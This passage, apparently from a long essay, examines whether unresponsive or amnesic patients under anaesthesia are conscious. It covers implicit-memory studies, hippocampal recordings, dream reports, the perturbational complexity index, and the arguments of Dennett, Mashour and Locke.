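fraction = Cⁿ ÷ (Cⁿ + C₅₀ⁿ)

where C₅₀ is the concentration at which half of people show the effect, and n determines how sharply the fraction rises around that point. Suppose, for illustration, that C₅₀ for propofol is 0.9 for losing lasting memory and 3 for losing responsiveness, and that n is 4 for both. At a concentration of 1.5, about 89 per cent of people would form no lasting memory, and only 6 per cent would be unresponsive. At least 83 per cent would therefore be able to respond and would later remember nothing. An observer who waited until the next day and took their lack of memory as a sign of unconsciousness would be wrong about nearly all of them.

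Patients under general anaesthesia pass through this range twice. After a quick injection, they may be in it for only a few seconds as they lose consciousness. They can be in it for much longer as they wake, because the drug leaves the brain slowly. This probably happened to McCredie in the recovery room. The effect on memory may also outlast the drug. Kordas describes cultured brain cells in which the extra background inhibition was still detectable 24 hours after exposure to etomidate or sevoflurane, though nobody knows how well cultured cells represent a patient.

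A patient can also enter the range in the middle of an operation if the dose is too low. This is the most likely explanation for most of the forearm responses that patients later forget.

### Levinson's staged crisis

Sedated patients are aware but form no lasting memory. Researchers have also looked for the reverse, a lasting memory trace in someone who showed no sign of awareness. Much of this work goes back to an experiment that Bernard Levinson published in 1965. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on what people know without realising it, describes the experiment in some detail.

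Levinson had the anaesthetist stage a scripted emergency during ten operations. With the patient under general anaesthesia, the anaesthetist called for a pause and said, "I don't like the patient's colour. Much too blue." The anaesthetist then said the patient would get more oxygen, and after a while told the surgeon that things were better and the operation could go on. A month later, under hypnosis, four of the ten patients repeated the words almost exactly. Another four vaguely remembered someone talking, and some of these could identify the anaesthetist. The other two remembered nothing.

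Levinson also recorded the patients' EEGs. High-voltage slow waves increased when the anaesthetist spoke and subsided only some minutes after the reassuring words at the end. This happened even in patients who recalled nothing under hypnosis.

Hypnosis is a poor way to test memory, which makes the four near-exact repetitions less convincing. Hypnotised people are suggestible and often confidently remember things that never happened. If the hypnotist knows the script, a leading question or a change in tone can guide the patient towards it. Levinson also had no comparison group of patients who had heard a harmless conversation. With such a group, he could have asked judges to match each recollection to a script without knowing which one the patient had heard.

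The EEG change doesn't depend on hypnosis, but it has other possible causes. The surgeon stopped operating during the fake crisis, and that pause alone could have altered the EEG. A real change in the patient's oxygen or anaesthetic gas could also have altered it, if the anaesthetist made one to keep up the act. Even if the EEG changed in response to the voice, that would show only that the brain had registered a sound.

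Levinson also did not know whether his patients were unconscious, because the forearm technique did not yet exist. If the four patients really remembered the words, they may have been awake when they heard them.

### Controlled tests of implicit memory

Later researchers mostly replaced hypnosis with tests in which patients don't try to remember anything. In word-stem completion, for example, patients hear a recording of words such as "guitar" during the operation. Afterwards the researcher shows them "gui-" and asks for the first word that comes to mind. If patients who heard "guitar" say it more often than those who heard other words, the recording has left a trace, even if none of them remembers hearing it.

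In *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia* (2021), Linassi, Obert and colleagues combined 61 studies that used tests of this kind. They left out studies that relied on hypnosis or had no control group. The 61 studies covered 3,906 patients in 119 groups, and researchers reported implicit memory in 43 of those groups (36 per cent).

The 36 per cent is the share of groups, not of patients, that showed implicit memory, and a group in which the recording had a barely detectable effect counts as much as one with a strong effect. The figure is still too high to be explained by chance alone. If no patient had formed any implicit memory and each group had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about six of the 119 groups would have been positive. For selective publication to explain all 43, researchers would have had to leave more than 700 negative groups unpublished. Some researchers could have tried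 several tests and emphasised the one that worked, which would raise the false-positive rate, but that rate would have to be very high to account for all the positive groups.

The patients may have been conscious when they heard the words. In the introduction to their 2021 review, Linassi and colleagues attribute the gap between forearm responses and later recall to awareness during the operation followed by amnesia. Patients who were aware and then forgot could also have contributed the implicit memories. Several of the review's results fit this idea. Implicit memory was more likely in groups that included seriously ill patients, to whom anaesthetists often give less anaesthetic because their hearts tolerate it poorly. It was less likely in patients who had received a benzodiazepine, such as midazolam, before a general anaesthetic, though this result was of borderline statistical significance.

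The difference between general anaesthesia and deep sedation is more surprising, because one would expect the larger combination of drugs used in general anaesthesia to leave fewer traces of memory. Researchers reported implicit memory in 42 of the 103 groups under general anaesthesia, but in only one of the 16 groups under deep sedation, in which patients breathed for themselves and did not respond to shaking. Linassi and colleagues point out that most general anaesthetics in these studies included a neuromuscular blocker. Without one, a patient has to be deeply sedated to lie still. Surgery may also matter, because stress hormones can strengthen memories, and several of the sedation studies involved no surgery. With only one positive group, though, the estimate for sedation is very uncertain.

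To find out whether implicit memory can form without awareness, researchers need to test awareness while a recording is playing. Russell and Wang did this in a 1997 study of 68 women, who were played information during surgery. None of the women responded in the forearm test, and the study found no evidence afterwards of explicit or implicit memory. This suggests that adequately anaesthetised patients store nothing, and that positive results in other studies came from patients who were awake for part of the recording.

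However, this is only one study, and 68 people may be too few to reveal a small effect. It also used only one recording and one set of tests, so its negative result can't rule out every kind of trace. Linassi and colleagues' count doesn't settle the question either, because nobody knows which patients in the 43 positive groups would have squeezed a hand.

### Tones and stories in the anaesthetised hippocampus

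Another approach is to record hippocampal activity during anaesthesia, without relying on any later test. Katlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus*, did this in seven patients under propofol who were having part of the temporal lobe removed to treat severe epilepsy. The surgeons first removed the outer part of the lobe, which exposed the hippocampus. They then paused the operation for about half an hour, as the patients had agreed beforehand, and inserted a Neuropixels probe into tissue they were about to remove. The probe is a thin shaft with hundreds of tiny sensors that could pick up the firing of individual nerve cells.

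Some of the patients heard 300 short tones, 80 per cent at one pitch and 20 per cent at another. In the two patients who had the full version of the test, the researchers swapped the common and rare tones halfway through, because otherwise a cell that responded more to high notes could have been mistaken for one that detected rare tones. The researchers then trained a computer program to tell from the cells' activity which kind of tone the patient had just heard.

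The program identified the pitch correctly about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was much worse at telling rare tones from common ones, with an accuracy between chance (50 per cent) and 53 per cent. That result was statistically significant for the two patients together but not for one of them alone. Accuracy was somewhat higher, at up to 62 per cent, with slower electrical signals from the same probe.

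The difference between rare and common tones grew over about ten minutes. Sameer Sheth, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that the program could not detect it in the first few minutes (*The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia*). The researchers originally called this learning, including in their title, but two referees objected, according to the reports and replies that *Nature* has published. The same trend could come from a gradual change in the depth of anaesthesia, from the probe losing contact with some cells and picking up others, or from adaptation, in which cells respond less and less to a repeated sound. The researchers answered that their software had found no sign of cells dropping out, but conceded that the evidence for learning was "suggestive, not probative" and changed "learning" to "plasticity". One referee thought the new word did not solve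 the problem.

Responding to a rare tone is also fairly simple. Researchers distinguish a local surprise, such as one high note among low ones, from a global surprise, which breaks a longer pattern. Kordas reports that under propofol the auditory cortex can still respond to local surprises after patients become unresponsive, but its responses to global surprises are much weaker. The tones in this study tested only responses to local surprises.

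Four patients listened to podcast stories, and the results are harder to explain by adaptation. The researchers recorded 375 cells, many of which fired differently for different parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, or for words with different kinds of meaning. Cells also tended to fire slightly more for words that were unexpected in context, though the average correlation was only 0.06. At the referees' request, the researchers added recordings of 356 cells from ten people who had heard the same podcasts while awake, and the results were similar. Three of the ten had also taken part under anaesthesia.

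The comparison makes it less likely that the effects were a quirk of a few anaesthetised brains. The referees also worried that the cells might be following regularities in the sound, and the comparison doesn't fully rule this out. If speakers tend to pause after nouns, a cell that responds to pauses could seem to recognise nouns. The awake listeners heard the same pauses, so such a cell would behave the same way in both groups. The cells did respond strongly to word length, which is at least partly a matter of sound.

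Sheth told Scientific American that the cells were predicting the next word. The researchers were more cautious in the published exchange and added a note that their results do not necessarily imply active prediction. Neighbouring words in a story are related, so a cell's response to "birthday" will carry some information about "cake" even if the brain has not anticipated it. *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain*, the announcement from Sheth's institution, Baylor College of Medicine, goes further and says the discoveries suggest that language comprehension does not require consciousness. But a cell that distinguishes nouns from verbs is far from understanding a story. The announcement does add that the team studied only one drug and one region of the brain.

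### Were these patients unconscious?

These recordings show unconscious processing only if the patients were unconscious. The main evidence that they were is the anaesthetic itself. The researchers stated that the anaesthetists kept the BIS between 45 and 60. When referees asked how it had changed during the recordings, the researchers replied that they did not have access to the records, but that a change was very unlikely over such a short time. The patients also reported no memory of the sounds, but this is weak evidence because they had been given a drug that blocks memory.

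A BIS between 45 and 60 doesn't exclude consciousness, since patients in the forearm studies squeezed a hand at similar readings. Responses to commands to squeeze a free hand during the podcast would have been much better evidence than the monitor.

There are also good reasons to think that most or all of these patients were unconscious. The recordings were made several hours into the operation, when the anaesthetic was stable, rather than right after intubation, when forearm responses are common. The surgeons had paused, so there was less pain that might wake a patient. The chance that any given patient was awake was therefore probably low, but this estimate is based on patients in other studies, and with so few participants, even one who was awake would matter.

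The researchers suggest that some high-level processing survives propofol but consolidation fails, which would explain why the patients remembered nothing. However, roughly the same thing happens at lower doses to sedated patients who hold a conversation and forget it, and those patients are conscious. If the hippocampus responds to speech in much the same way whether or not a person is awake, its responses cannot show which state the person is in. One of the referees asked which signals do distinguish conscious from unconscious processing, and suggested that these may be found in the cortex, where propofol more clearly weakens the response to sound.

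The patients' brains sorted words and changed with experience for ten minutes. This may have happened without any awareness, or one of the patients may have been awake, which would be another example of experience without later memory. A trace in the hippocampus is compatible with both possibilities, and so is a patient completing "gui-" as "guitar" the next day. Such a trace would prove awareness only if an unconscious brain could not produce it, and these recordings suggest that it probably can.

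## Dreams under anaesthesia and the brain measures built on them

A person dreaming under anaesthesia may not squeeze a hand when asked, so the most direct way to detect dreaming is to wake them and ask about it. Researchers have long done this with sleepers, and more recently with anaesthetised volunteers. They have also used the reports to calibrate a brain measure that doesn't require a report. If a drug erases the memory of some dreams before they are reported, it could distort both the reports and the measure.

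### Waking a volunteer and asking at once

For *Foundations of Human Consciousness* (2021), Scheinin, Kantonen and colleagues in Turku, Finland, gave 39 healthy young men either propofol or dexmedetomidine, a sedative from which people are fairly easy to rouse. Each man heard sentences through headphones and pressed one of two handles to show whether the last word made sense. The researchers raised the dose in steps until he pressed neither handle for ten sentences in a row, then kept it steady for at least 13 minutes. With the drug still running, they called his name, shook his shoulder if necessary, and immediately asked whether he had been dreaming. After a brain scan they interviewed him in more detail, then left him to drift off again and tried to repeat the procedure.

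Two judges sorted the interviews into types. Some men remembered nothing. Others gave "white reports", in which they were sure they had experienced something but could not say what. Still others described dreams, which sometimes included the laboratory. The judges counted a man as aware of his surroundings only if he described something real that he could not have expected, since he might easily dream about a scanner he had just lain down in.

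The researchers roused 13 of the 19 men on propofol and 16 of the 20 on dexmedetomidine. With both drugs, 80 per cent of the interviews included some experience, counting white reports. Only two men showed signs of having been aware of their surroundings. In Noreika's earlier study of four drugs (2011), volunteers recalled experiences in almost 60 per cent of sessions. About 8 per cent of the surgical patients questioned in Oman reported dreams. Surgical patients usually receive more anaesthetic than volunteers, and researchers question them later, so they may have fewer dreams, forget more of them, or both.

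Some philosophers doubt that dream reports describe experiences during sleep at all. A more practical worry is that the dream may have occurred as the person was waking. Rousing the men without stopping the drug reduces this risk because they spend less time half awake. White reports are also evidence that people can forget the content of an experience within moments. Forgetting probably sometimes removes the impression of having experienced something as well.

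### The volunteers nobody could interview

The Turku group later gave 160 men a fixed dose of one of four anaesthetics, or a placebo, for an hour (Kantonen, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2023, *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*). The researchers chose doses they expected to make half the men unresponsive. Every two and a half minutes, a recording asked each man to press the handles twice. At the end, the researchers stopped the drug, woke the unresponsive men and tried to interview them.

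| Drug | Unresponsive | Interviewed | Reported experience | Possible share of all unresponsive men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 15 | 11 | 4 (36%) | 27–53% |
| Dexmedetomidine | 20 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 75–85% |
| Sevoflurane | 30 | 11 | 5 (45%) | 17–80% |
| S-ketamine | 7 | 0 | None available | 0–100% |

The last column shows what the percentage would be if none, or all, of the men without an interview had experiences to report. The missing interviews hardly affect the result for dexmedetomidine, but they could change the sevoflurane result so much that 45 per cent is a poor guide to the group as a whole. None of the seven men on S-ketamine, a form of ketamine, could be interviewed immediately, because the drug was still affecting them.

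The missing men probably differed from the others, since in the 2021 study the men nobody could rouse had more of the drug in their blood. Deeper anaesthesia may stop dreams or make people forget them, so a lower rate of reports among these men would not show that they had fewer experiences.

The same uncertainty affects the propofol results, with dreams reported in 80 per cent of interviews in 2021 and 36 per cent in 2023. Plasma propofol averaged about 1.9 micrograms per millilitre in the unresponsive men in 2023, compared with about 1.1 in the men roused in 2021. The comparison is rough because one study sampled blood from arteries and the other from veins. The extra propofol could have prevented dreams or erased the memory of them. Men on dexmedetomidine also had higher drug concentrations in 2023, but their rate of reports was about the same as in 2021.

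### Why ketamine matters

An anaesthetic dose of ketamine leaves people as unresponsive as propofol does, but those given ketamine often describe experiences when they wake. Surgical patients have reported dreams unrelated to the operation since the drug's early years. *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015) compared ketamine with propofol and xenon in 18 volunteers, six on each drug. Under anaesthesia, none of the 18 reacted to any outside stimulus.

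All six volunteers given ketamine reported long, vivid dreams with a plot and strong emotions. None of the 12 given propofol or xenon reported any definite experience, although one given xenon had an impression of having felt something just before waking. Four of the ketamine volunteers also hallucinated as they woke up. They could distinguish these distortions of the room from the longer dream that came first, which makes it less likely that the whole dream happened while they were waking up.

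Responsiveness therefore cannot distinguish the conscious volunteers from the others. A brain measure that falls whenever people stop responding would wrongly classify the ketamine dreamers as unconscious.

### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how the brain reacts to a small jolt. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced it on the basis of a theory about what consciousness requires. According to the theory, many areas of the cortex have to influence one another (integration), and they have to respond in different ways (differentiation). Researchers calculate the index as follows:

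1. A coil held against the scalp gives off a brief magnetic pulse, which sets off electrical activity in the cortex underneath. This is transcranial magnetic stimulation.
2. About 60 electrodes record the EEG "echo" of the pulse. The researchers repeat the pulse every two seconds or so, often 200 times, and average the recordings so that unrelated activity largely cancels out.
3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the echo came from during roughly the first third of a second. It fills in a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment, entering 1 where the pulse caused significant activity and 0 elsewhere.
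4. A compression program, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many different patterns it needs to describe the grid. A repetitive grid needs few.
5. The researchers divide this count by the count for a random grid with the same share of 1s:

PCI = patterns in the recorded grid ÷ patterns expected in a random grid

Under propofol, the echo fades close to where it began, so most of the grid is empty. Under xenon, one slow wave spreads across the cortex, so the rows look much alike. Both grids compress well and give a low PCI, the propofol grid because it lacks integration and the xenon grid because it lacks differentiation. In an awake person, the activity moves between areas and changes as it goes, so the grid is harder to compress.

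Muscle activity inflated the measured EEG complexity in Halder's volunteers until the drug paralysed them. Averaging the EEG responses to many pulses should remove most of this activity, except for twitches that the pulses cause. Measuring the index in awake, paralysed volunteers would test whether averaging does this.

These are the ranges that Casali reported in 2013, with the later ketamine result from Sarasso and colleagues:

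| State | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Unresponsive under ketamine, with dreams reported later | 0.35–0.55 |
| Sedated with propofol, responding only to a loud voice or a shake | 0.34–0.42 |
| Unresponsive under midazolam | 0.23–0.31 |
| Unresponsive under propofol | 0.13–0.30 |
| Unresponsive under xenon | 0.12–0.31 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |

One volunteer also had a value of 0.46 during REM sleep, the stage most associated with vivid dreams, and reported a dream on waking.

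### The 2016 validation

To make the index usable as a test, *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) set a cut-off using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. Some were healthy, and others had brain injuries but could communicate. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) reports that the cut-off was 0.31, and that wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia counted as conscious, while non-REM sleep and anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon counted as unconscious.

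In *Consciousness and complexity*, a review by some of the index's developers, Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021) explicitly count someone as conscious if they report an experience at the time, as awake people do, or afterwards, as people do on waking from a dream or from ketamine. Small but reliable signs in a patient's behaviour also count. Anyone with none of these counts as unconscious.

In 2016 the cut-off separated the two groups without error. The researchers chose it to fit these same people, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. But a perfect cut-off is possible only if the two groups do not overlap, and most measures of consciousness have not produced such a clean separation.

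### Results in locked-in and vegetative patients

The index does not require patients to hear, understand or do anything, so it could help where a test of command-following fails. In 2013, Casali found values of 0.51 to 0.62 in two locked-in patients who could answer with their eyes, well within the range for healthy, awake people. Values were 0.19 to 0.31 in six vegetative patients and 0.32 to 0.49 in six minimally conscious patients.

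The larger study in 2016 tested the cut-off on new patients and identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7 per cent). In Moscow, Sinitsyn and colleagues used the same cut-off in 2020 and identified 11 of 12. By contrast, the command-following tests in the 353-patient study detected only 38 per cent of patients who visibly obeyed commands or spoke. The patients differed, but the gap is large, probably because the index does not depend on a patient's attention and persistence.

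Of the 43 vegetative patients in the 2016 study, nine had values above the cut-off, 21 had low values, and 13 had no measurable response to the pulse. In Moscow, four of 11 were above the cut-off. Altogether, 13 of 54 patients, or about a quarter, had an index in the conscious range. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that such patients "may retain a capacity for consciousness" that their behaviour does not show. Of the four in Moscow, three had a known outcome after six months; one had improved to the minimally conscious state and two had not changed.

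A value of zero is harder to interpret than a low one, because a pulse aimed at damaged cortex may cause no response even if other areas work well. Researchers therefore test several places and use the highest value, but in half of the Moscow patients they could stimulate only one place.

### A measure calibrated on people who remember

Suppose a volunteer on midazolam has a dream and forgets it before waking. The volunteer reports no experience, so the researchers count the recording as unconscious. If the recording is simple, it helps to put the index's cut-off for consciousness in the wrong place, and a patient in the same state will later be wrongly classed as unconscious. The circularity objection is that the index may therefore detect only experiences that people remember.

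Midazolam is a worrying example because it so readily causes amnesia. In the 2013 data, recordings under midazolam also had the highest average PCI of the four states labelled unconscious, at 0.28, and their highest value, 0.31, equalled the cut-off adopted later. The differences between those states were not statistically significant, so these results justify a closer look but are not evidence that the volunteers were dreaming.

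In the 2016 benchmark, everyone who had nothing to report had a low index. If forgotten dreams were common and came with complex echoes, as remembered ones do, some of these people should have had a high index. So either few people in the benchmark forgot an experience entirely, or forgotten experiences come with simple echoes. The critic has to argue for the second possibility, perhaps by proposing that complexity tracks the brain's ability to store an experience.

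Results from two groups count against that idea. The volunteers who responded only to a loud voice or a shake had values of 0.34 to 0.42, all above the cut-off, though people sedated this deeply with propofol usually form few lasting memories. Almost all the minimally conscious patients were also above the cut-off. They too are likely to have poor memory, and researchers judged them conscious from their behaviour, not from later reports. The index therefore seems to detect connected consciousness even when people will remember little of it.

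Researchers could test this directly by measuring PCI in sedated people who hold a conversation and later forget it, or in surgical patients who answer by moving a free hand. But neither experiment would reveal a forgotten dream, because a disconnected dreamer gives no sign at the time and later memory is the only evidence from the person. The objection therefore still applies to disconnected consciousness.

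### How far the replies go

The first reply is that the measures agree across many conditions. Sarasso and colleagues found 182 studies of brain complexity in sleep, anaesthesia, epilepsy and brain injury. Every study that compared conscious and unconscious states found higher complexity in the conscious ones. The index is therefore unlikely to detect only the effects of one drug, since propofol and xenon act in different ways and sleep involves no drug. But if these studies used the same rule to decide who was conscious, they could share its mistakes. People also form few memories in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics, so a measure of memory could show a similar pattern. Many of the studies used ordinary EEG without a magnetic pulse, and some of the complexity they found may have come from muscle activity.

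Sarasso and colleagues gave another reply in their ketamine study. They thought it unlikely that all 12 volunteers on propofol and xenon had forgotten their dreams, because the volunteers were healthy, had received only one anaesthetic and answered within minutes of becoming responsive. Questioning people promptly does help, as the Turku interviews show. But propofol may impair memory even in healthy volunteers, and people can forget a dream within a few minutes. The reply therefore makes widespread forgetting less likely but doesn't rule it out.

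Studies of deep sleep show why it matters when researchers ask about experience, and whom they ask. The Turku volunteers also slept in the scanner, after at least 30 hours awake. When Scheinin and colleagues woke them from the deepest stage of non-REM sleep, they reported some experience in 83 per cent of interviews, again counting white reports. Casali had treated non-REM sleep as unconscious in 2013. Sleep-deprived men in a scanner may not be typical, and the 2013 recordings came from early in the night, when dreams are probably rarer. Even so, sleep stage alone is not enough to label a person unconscious.

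The strongest reply is that the researchers designed the index from theory rather than fitting it to people's reports. It measures integration and differentiation, which theorists had linked to consciousness years earlier. In 2013, Casali proposed ketamine as a further test, since people on it are conscious but disconnected. The values in 2015 were high, as predicted, even though the volunteers were deeply unresponsive and their EEG showed some slow waves. If the index had tracked responsiveness, it would have been low.

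*General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* describes how the index falls in anaesthetised rats, and suggests that brief silences in groups of nerve cells cut the echo short. That would explain why the echo becomes simple, but it would not show that a simple echo means there is no experience. A theorist who thinks that a faint feeling needs little complexity will not accept that inference.

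A high index is therefore better evidence of consciousness than a low one is of its absence. If an unresponsive patient's index is as high as in people who are awake or who later describe dreams, that is a good reason to treat the patient as possibly conscious. A low value resembles the results of people who reported nothing, but some of them may have had experiences and forgotten them.

### Separating consciousness from connection to the outside world

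Most comparisons of waking and anaesthesia mix several changes together. People stop responding, lose contact with their surroundings and may stop having experiences, while the drug also has unrelated effects on brain activity. The Turku scans separated some of these changes by comparing men who had similar amounts of a drug in their blood but differed in whether they responded.

In the 2021 study, the clearest differences were in the thalamus, two parts of the cingulate cortex near the midline, and the angular gyri towards the back of the brain. Large areas of cortex were already less active while the men could still respond, so that reduction alone could not explain why they lost contact. In the 2023 study, the thalamus was again less active in unresponsive men given propofol, dexmedetomidine or sevoflurane, but not in those given S-ketamine.

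Scheinin and colleagues describe the regions they found as a network critical for consciousness, but their interviews suggest a narrower conclusion. Most of the unresponsive men they could interview had been having experiences, so the study largely compared people who were aware of their surroundings with people who were dreaming. This comparison is better evidence about connectedness than about whether someone has any experience.

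Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, examined several measures of ordinary EEG, recorded without a magnetic pulse. They tested how well each measure distinguished anaesthesia from wakefulness and, separately, how well it distinguished people who reported experience from people who did not. The results of the two tests can differ only because some people report experiences after anaesthesia, as the ketamine volunteers did. A measure that does well only on the first test may be detecting the drug or the loss of contact with the surroundings.

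*Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* describes a computer program that gives an EEG two scores, one for arousal and one for awareness. A dreaming sleeper should score low on arousal and high on awareness. The awareness score agreed closely with PCI, with correlations of 0.87 in sleep, 0.89 under anaesthesia and 0.77 in brain-injured patients. This agreement is useful because an EEG is much easier to record than the responses to a magnetic pulse that PCI requires. But if PCI misses forgotten experiences, the awareness score will probably miss them too.

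Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) designed *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* to compare dreaming with its absence in people on the same drug and at the same level of sedation. In Oslo, they sedated 20 volunteers with propofol until only a loud call and a firm squeeze of the shoulder muscle would rouse them. They planned up to three awakenings for each person. Before each awakening, they recorded the brain's response to magnetic pulses and a minute of ordinary EEG. They then asked what the person had experienced, and one volunteer answered, "I was part of that wolf pack."

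This design removes much of the confusion between dreams and drug effects, but it still relies on memory to identify who dreamed. It also depends on the person's state staying the same throughout the recording. Three hundred pulses at two-second intervals take ten minutes, but a report on waking may describe only the last few moments. A dream that began three minutes before waking would fill the one-minute EEG recording but overlap with only about a fifth of the pulses.

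## Dennett's imaginary anaesthetic of paralysis and forgetting

An interviewer cannot find out about a dream if a drug erases the memory of it before the dreamer wakes. Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, raised the same difficulty in a thought experiment about surgery. He imagined adding a small amount of an amnestic, a drug that causes forgetting, to curare, which paralyses people without dulling pain. The amnestic leaves experience and memory untouched for *n* hours, then erases all memory of those hours.

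A patient given the mixture would feel the whole operation, lie still and wake without a complaint. Dennett thinks most people would reject it as a substitute for anaesthesia, even if it were cheaper and safer. He had met a few who said they would happily accept it, and he blamed the influence of a philosophical theory that reduces pain to behaviour. That may be unfair to some of them, since a person can agree that the operation would be agony and still not mind if they won't remember it. Derek Parfit's case of a painful operation that the patient forgets, which Savulescu retells in *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, raises that question of value, whereas Dennett was asking how anyone knows that ordinary anaesthetics are not this mixture.

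Dennett gives his reasons for asking in the version of the essay in his collection *Brainstorms* (1981). He points out that anaesthetists routinely used curare and also had several drugs that cause amnesia. A prominent anaesthetist told him that when they thought a patient might have been awake, "we give scopolamine to get us off the hook". This sometimes worked. One pharmacology textbook referred to "obstetrical amnesia or analgesia" as if forgetting pain and not feeling it were much the same.

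Dennett knew of no drug that did exactly what his amnestic does, and midazolam and propofol do not quite match it. They begin to weaken memory while the patient is still talking, whereas his drug leaves memory perfect until the *n* hours are up. He also noted that his patients could not signal in practice but could in principle, because someone could attach a signalling device to the nerves that control movement. Tunstall had published a simpler solution, the tourniquet, a year earlier.

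### Dennett's answer

A lack of complaints doesn't show that anaesthetics prevent pain, since patients given the mixture wouldn't complain either. Very deep anaesthesia shuts down almost the whole nervous system, which suggests the patient feels no pain, but anaesthetists avoid it because it comes close to killing the patient. At ordinary depths, a limb may still jerk away from the knife unless a neuromuscular blocker prevents it. Anaesthetists used to reply that an unconscious person cannot feel pain. Dennett thought this begged the question, because nobody had explained how to tell unconsciousness from an unusual kind of paralysis.

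His own answer depends on what the drugs do inside the brain:

1. Signals from an injury take two routes. An older, lower one drives withdrawal and distress, and a newer one leads to the cortex, which works out what has happened and where.
2. The reticular formation, a network in the brainstem, normally keeps the cortex aroused, so that an arriving signal sets off activity that spreads.
3. General anaesthetics suppress the reticular formation. The signal still reaches the cortex, but it dies out.
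4. The cortex therefore never finishes interpreting the signal as a pain.
5. Pain normally requires a finished interpretation, so the patient feels none, even if a limb jerks.

The last step is the doubtful one. To support it, Dennett cites cases in which people's pain seems to depend on what their injuries mean to them. Soldiers with serious battle wounds often show no discomfort in the safety of a field hospital, then complain bitterly when someone takes blood clumsily. Dennett also notes that patients who receive morphine before an injury say they feel no pain, while those who receive it afterwards often say that the pain is as strong as ever but they no longer mind it. He suggests that in the second group, signals on the older route had already shaped the interpretation, and the morphine came too late to undo it.

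These cases are good evidence that interpretation changes pain, but weaker evidence that pain requires it, since a patient might feel a raw hurt that the cortex never classifies. Dennett admits that ordinary intuitions support both views, and he prefers the stronger claim partly because it makes a better theory.

Later research supports Dennett's account of the drugs fairly well. Under propofol, the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse fades close to where it began, much as he supposed a pain signal would. Ketamine fits his account less well. He knew it does not suppress the reticular formation, and he found its use on animals disturbing. He also thought doctors had stopped giving it to people, which was true of the related drug phencyclidine but not of ketamine.

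But even a correct account of the drugs shows only that a sufficient dose of an ordinary anaesthetic differs from the imaginary mixture, not that a particular patient has had enough of it. The surgical patients who signalled pain with one hand and then forgot it were, for a few minutes, in much the position that Dennett imagined.

Dennett also mentions Brazier's suggestion that anaesthetics may disturb the hippocampus so badly that the patient forgets each moment as it passes. He describes this as "a sort of continuous amnesia of the specious present", the specious present being the brief stretch of time that seems to be happening now. A person who forgot that fast could not finish interpreting a signal, and so on Dennett's theory would feel no pain. The mixture is therefore horrific if *n* is five hours, but the amnestic might be a real anaesthetic if *n* is a small fraction of a second.

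Dennett thinks that no robot could satisfy all our beliefs about pain, because those beliefs conflict. People hold, for example, that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain and that pain is always awful, yet patients on morphine sincerely report intense pain that does not bother them. He concludes that the ordinary concept of pain is at fault, and that if physiologists ever develop a good theory of pain, engineers could in principle build a robot that fits the theory.

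### Inverse zombies

Thirty years later, in the extracts from *Inverse p-zombies*, Mashour and LaRock use awareness during surgery to argue against behaviourism, which they take to be the view that feeling is simply responding to stimuli. Philosophers usually argue against it with imaginary cases, but Mashour and LaRock think the paralysed patient who feels the operation and cannot respond is a real counterexample.

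A behaviourist could reply that the patient is still disposed to scream, and would do so if the blocker wore off. Patients who remember the operation also show behaviour later, when they complain about it. Dennett's amnestic would prevent the complaint, which makes his imaginary patient a purer inverse zombie than patients who remember. But his patient would also scream if the paralysis wore off during the operation. The example therefore refutes only a crude behaviourism that ignores what people would do if they could.

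Dennett's imaginary anaesthetic does not count against functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects, including effects on other mental states. A paralysed patient's pain can still cause fear and a wish to move. Mashour and LaRock regard functionalism as a plausible alternative, although they share the common worry that something could have the right causes and effects without any experience.

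Their more practical "hard problem of unconsciousness" is that doctors have no fully reliable way to establish that a patient is not conscious. They calculate that if 0.15 per cent of the 30 million general anaesthetics given in the United States each year involve awareness, 45,000 patients are affected. But that rate comes from patients who remembered, so the total leaves out anyone who, like Dennett's patient, was aware and then forgot. If, purely for illustration, another 1 per cent woke and forgot, that would add 300,000 people.

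Writers have since applied the term "inverse zombie" more widely. *Inverse zombies studied using anaesthesia* (BPS Research Digest, 2011) includes people who dream under anaesthesia, as Mashour and LaRock did. Gennaro, in *Anesthesia and Consciousness* (2018), associates the term with locked-in syndrome, which fits less well because most locked-in patients can answer with their eyes.

### Locke's sleeping man

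John Locke discussed forgotten experience in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Book II, chapter 1. Followers of Descartes held that the soul is always thinking, even in the deepest sleep, and that sleepers forget their thoughts. Locke wanted better proof than their word. He proposed waking a man from sound sleep and asking what he had just been thinking. If the man could recall nothing, Locke found it hard to believe that he had been thinking a moment before. He also mentioned a scholar with a good memory who claimed never to have dreamed until he had a fever in his mid-twenties.

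This is an early version of the evidential claim, and Locke was right to insist on asking at once. But when the Turku researchers asked at once, most of the sedated volunteers they interviewed reported some experience. The scholar's report is much weaker evidence, since he had presumably relied only on what he remembered the next morning.

Locke also argued, without relying on later memory, that nobody can think without being conscious of it at the time. By that standard, a patient who reports pain during surgery is conscious of it, whatever they remember the next day. Locke compared a soul whose thoughts vanish immediately to a looking-glass, which receives images but keeps none. He complained that such thoughts would be useless, but they could still be conscious.

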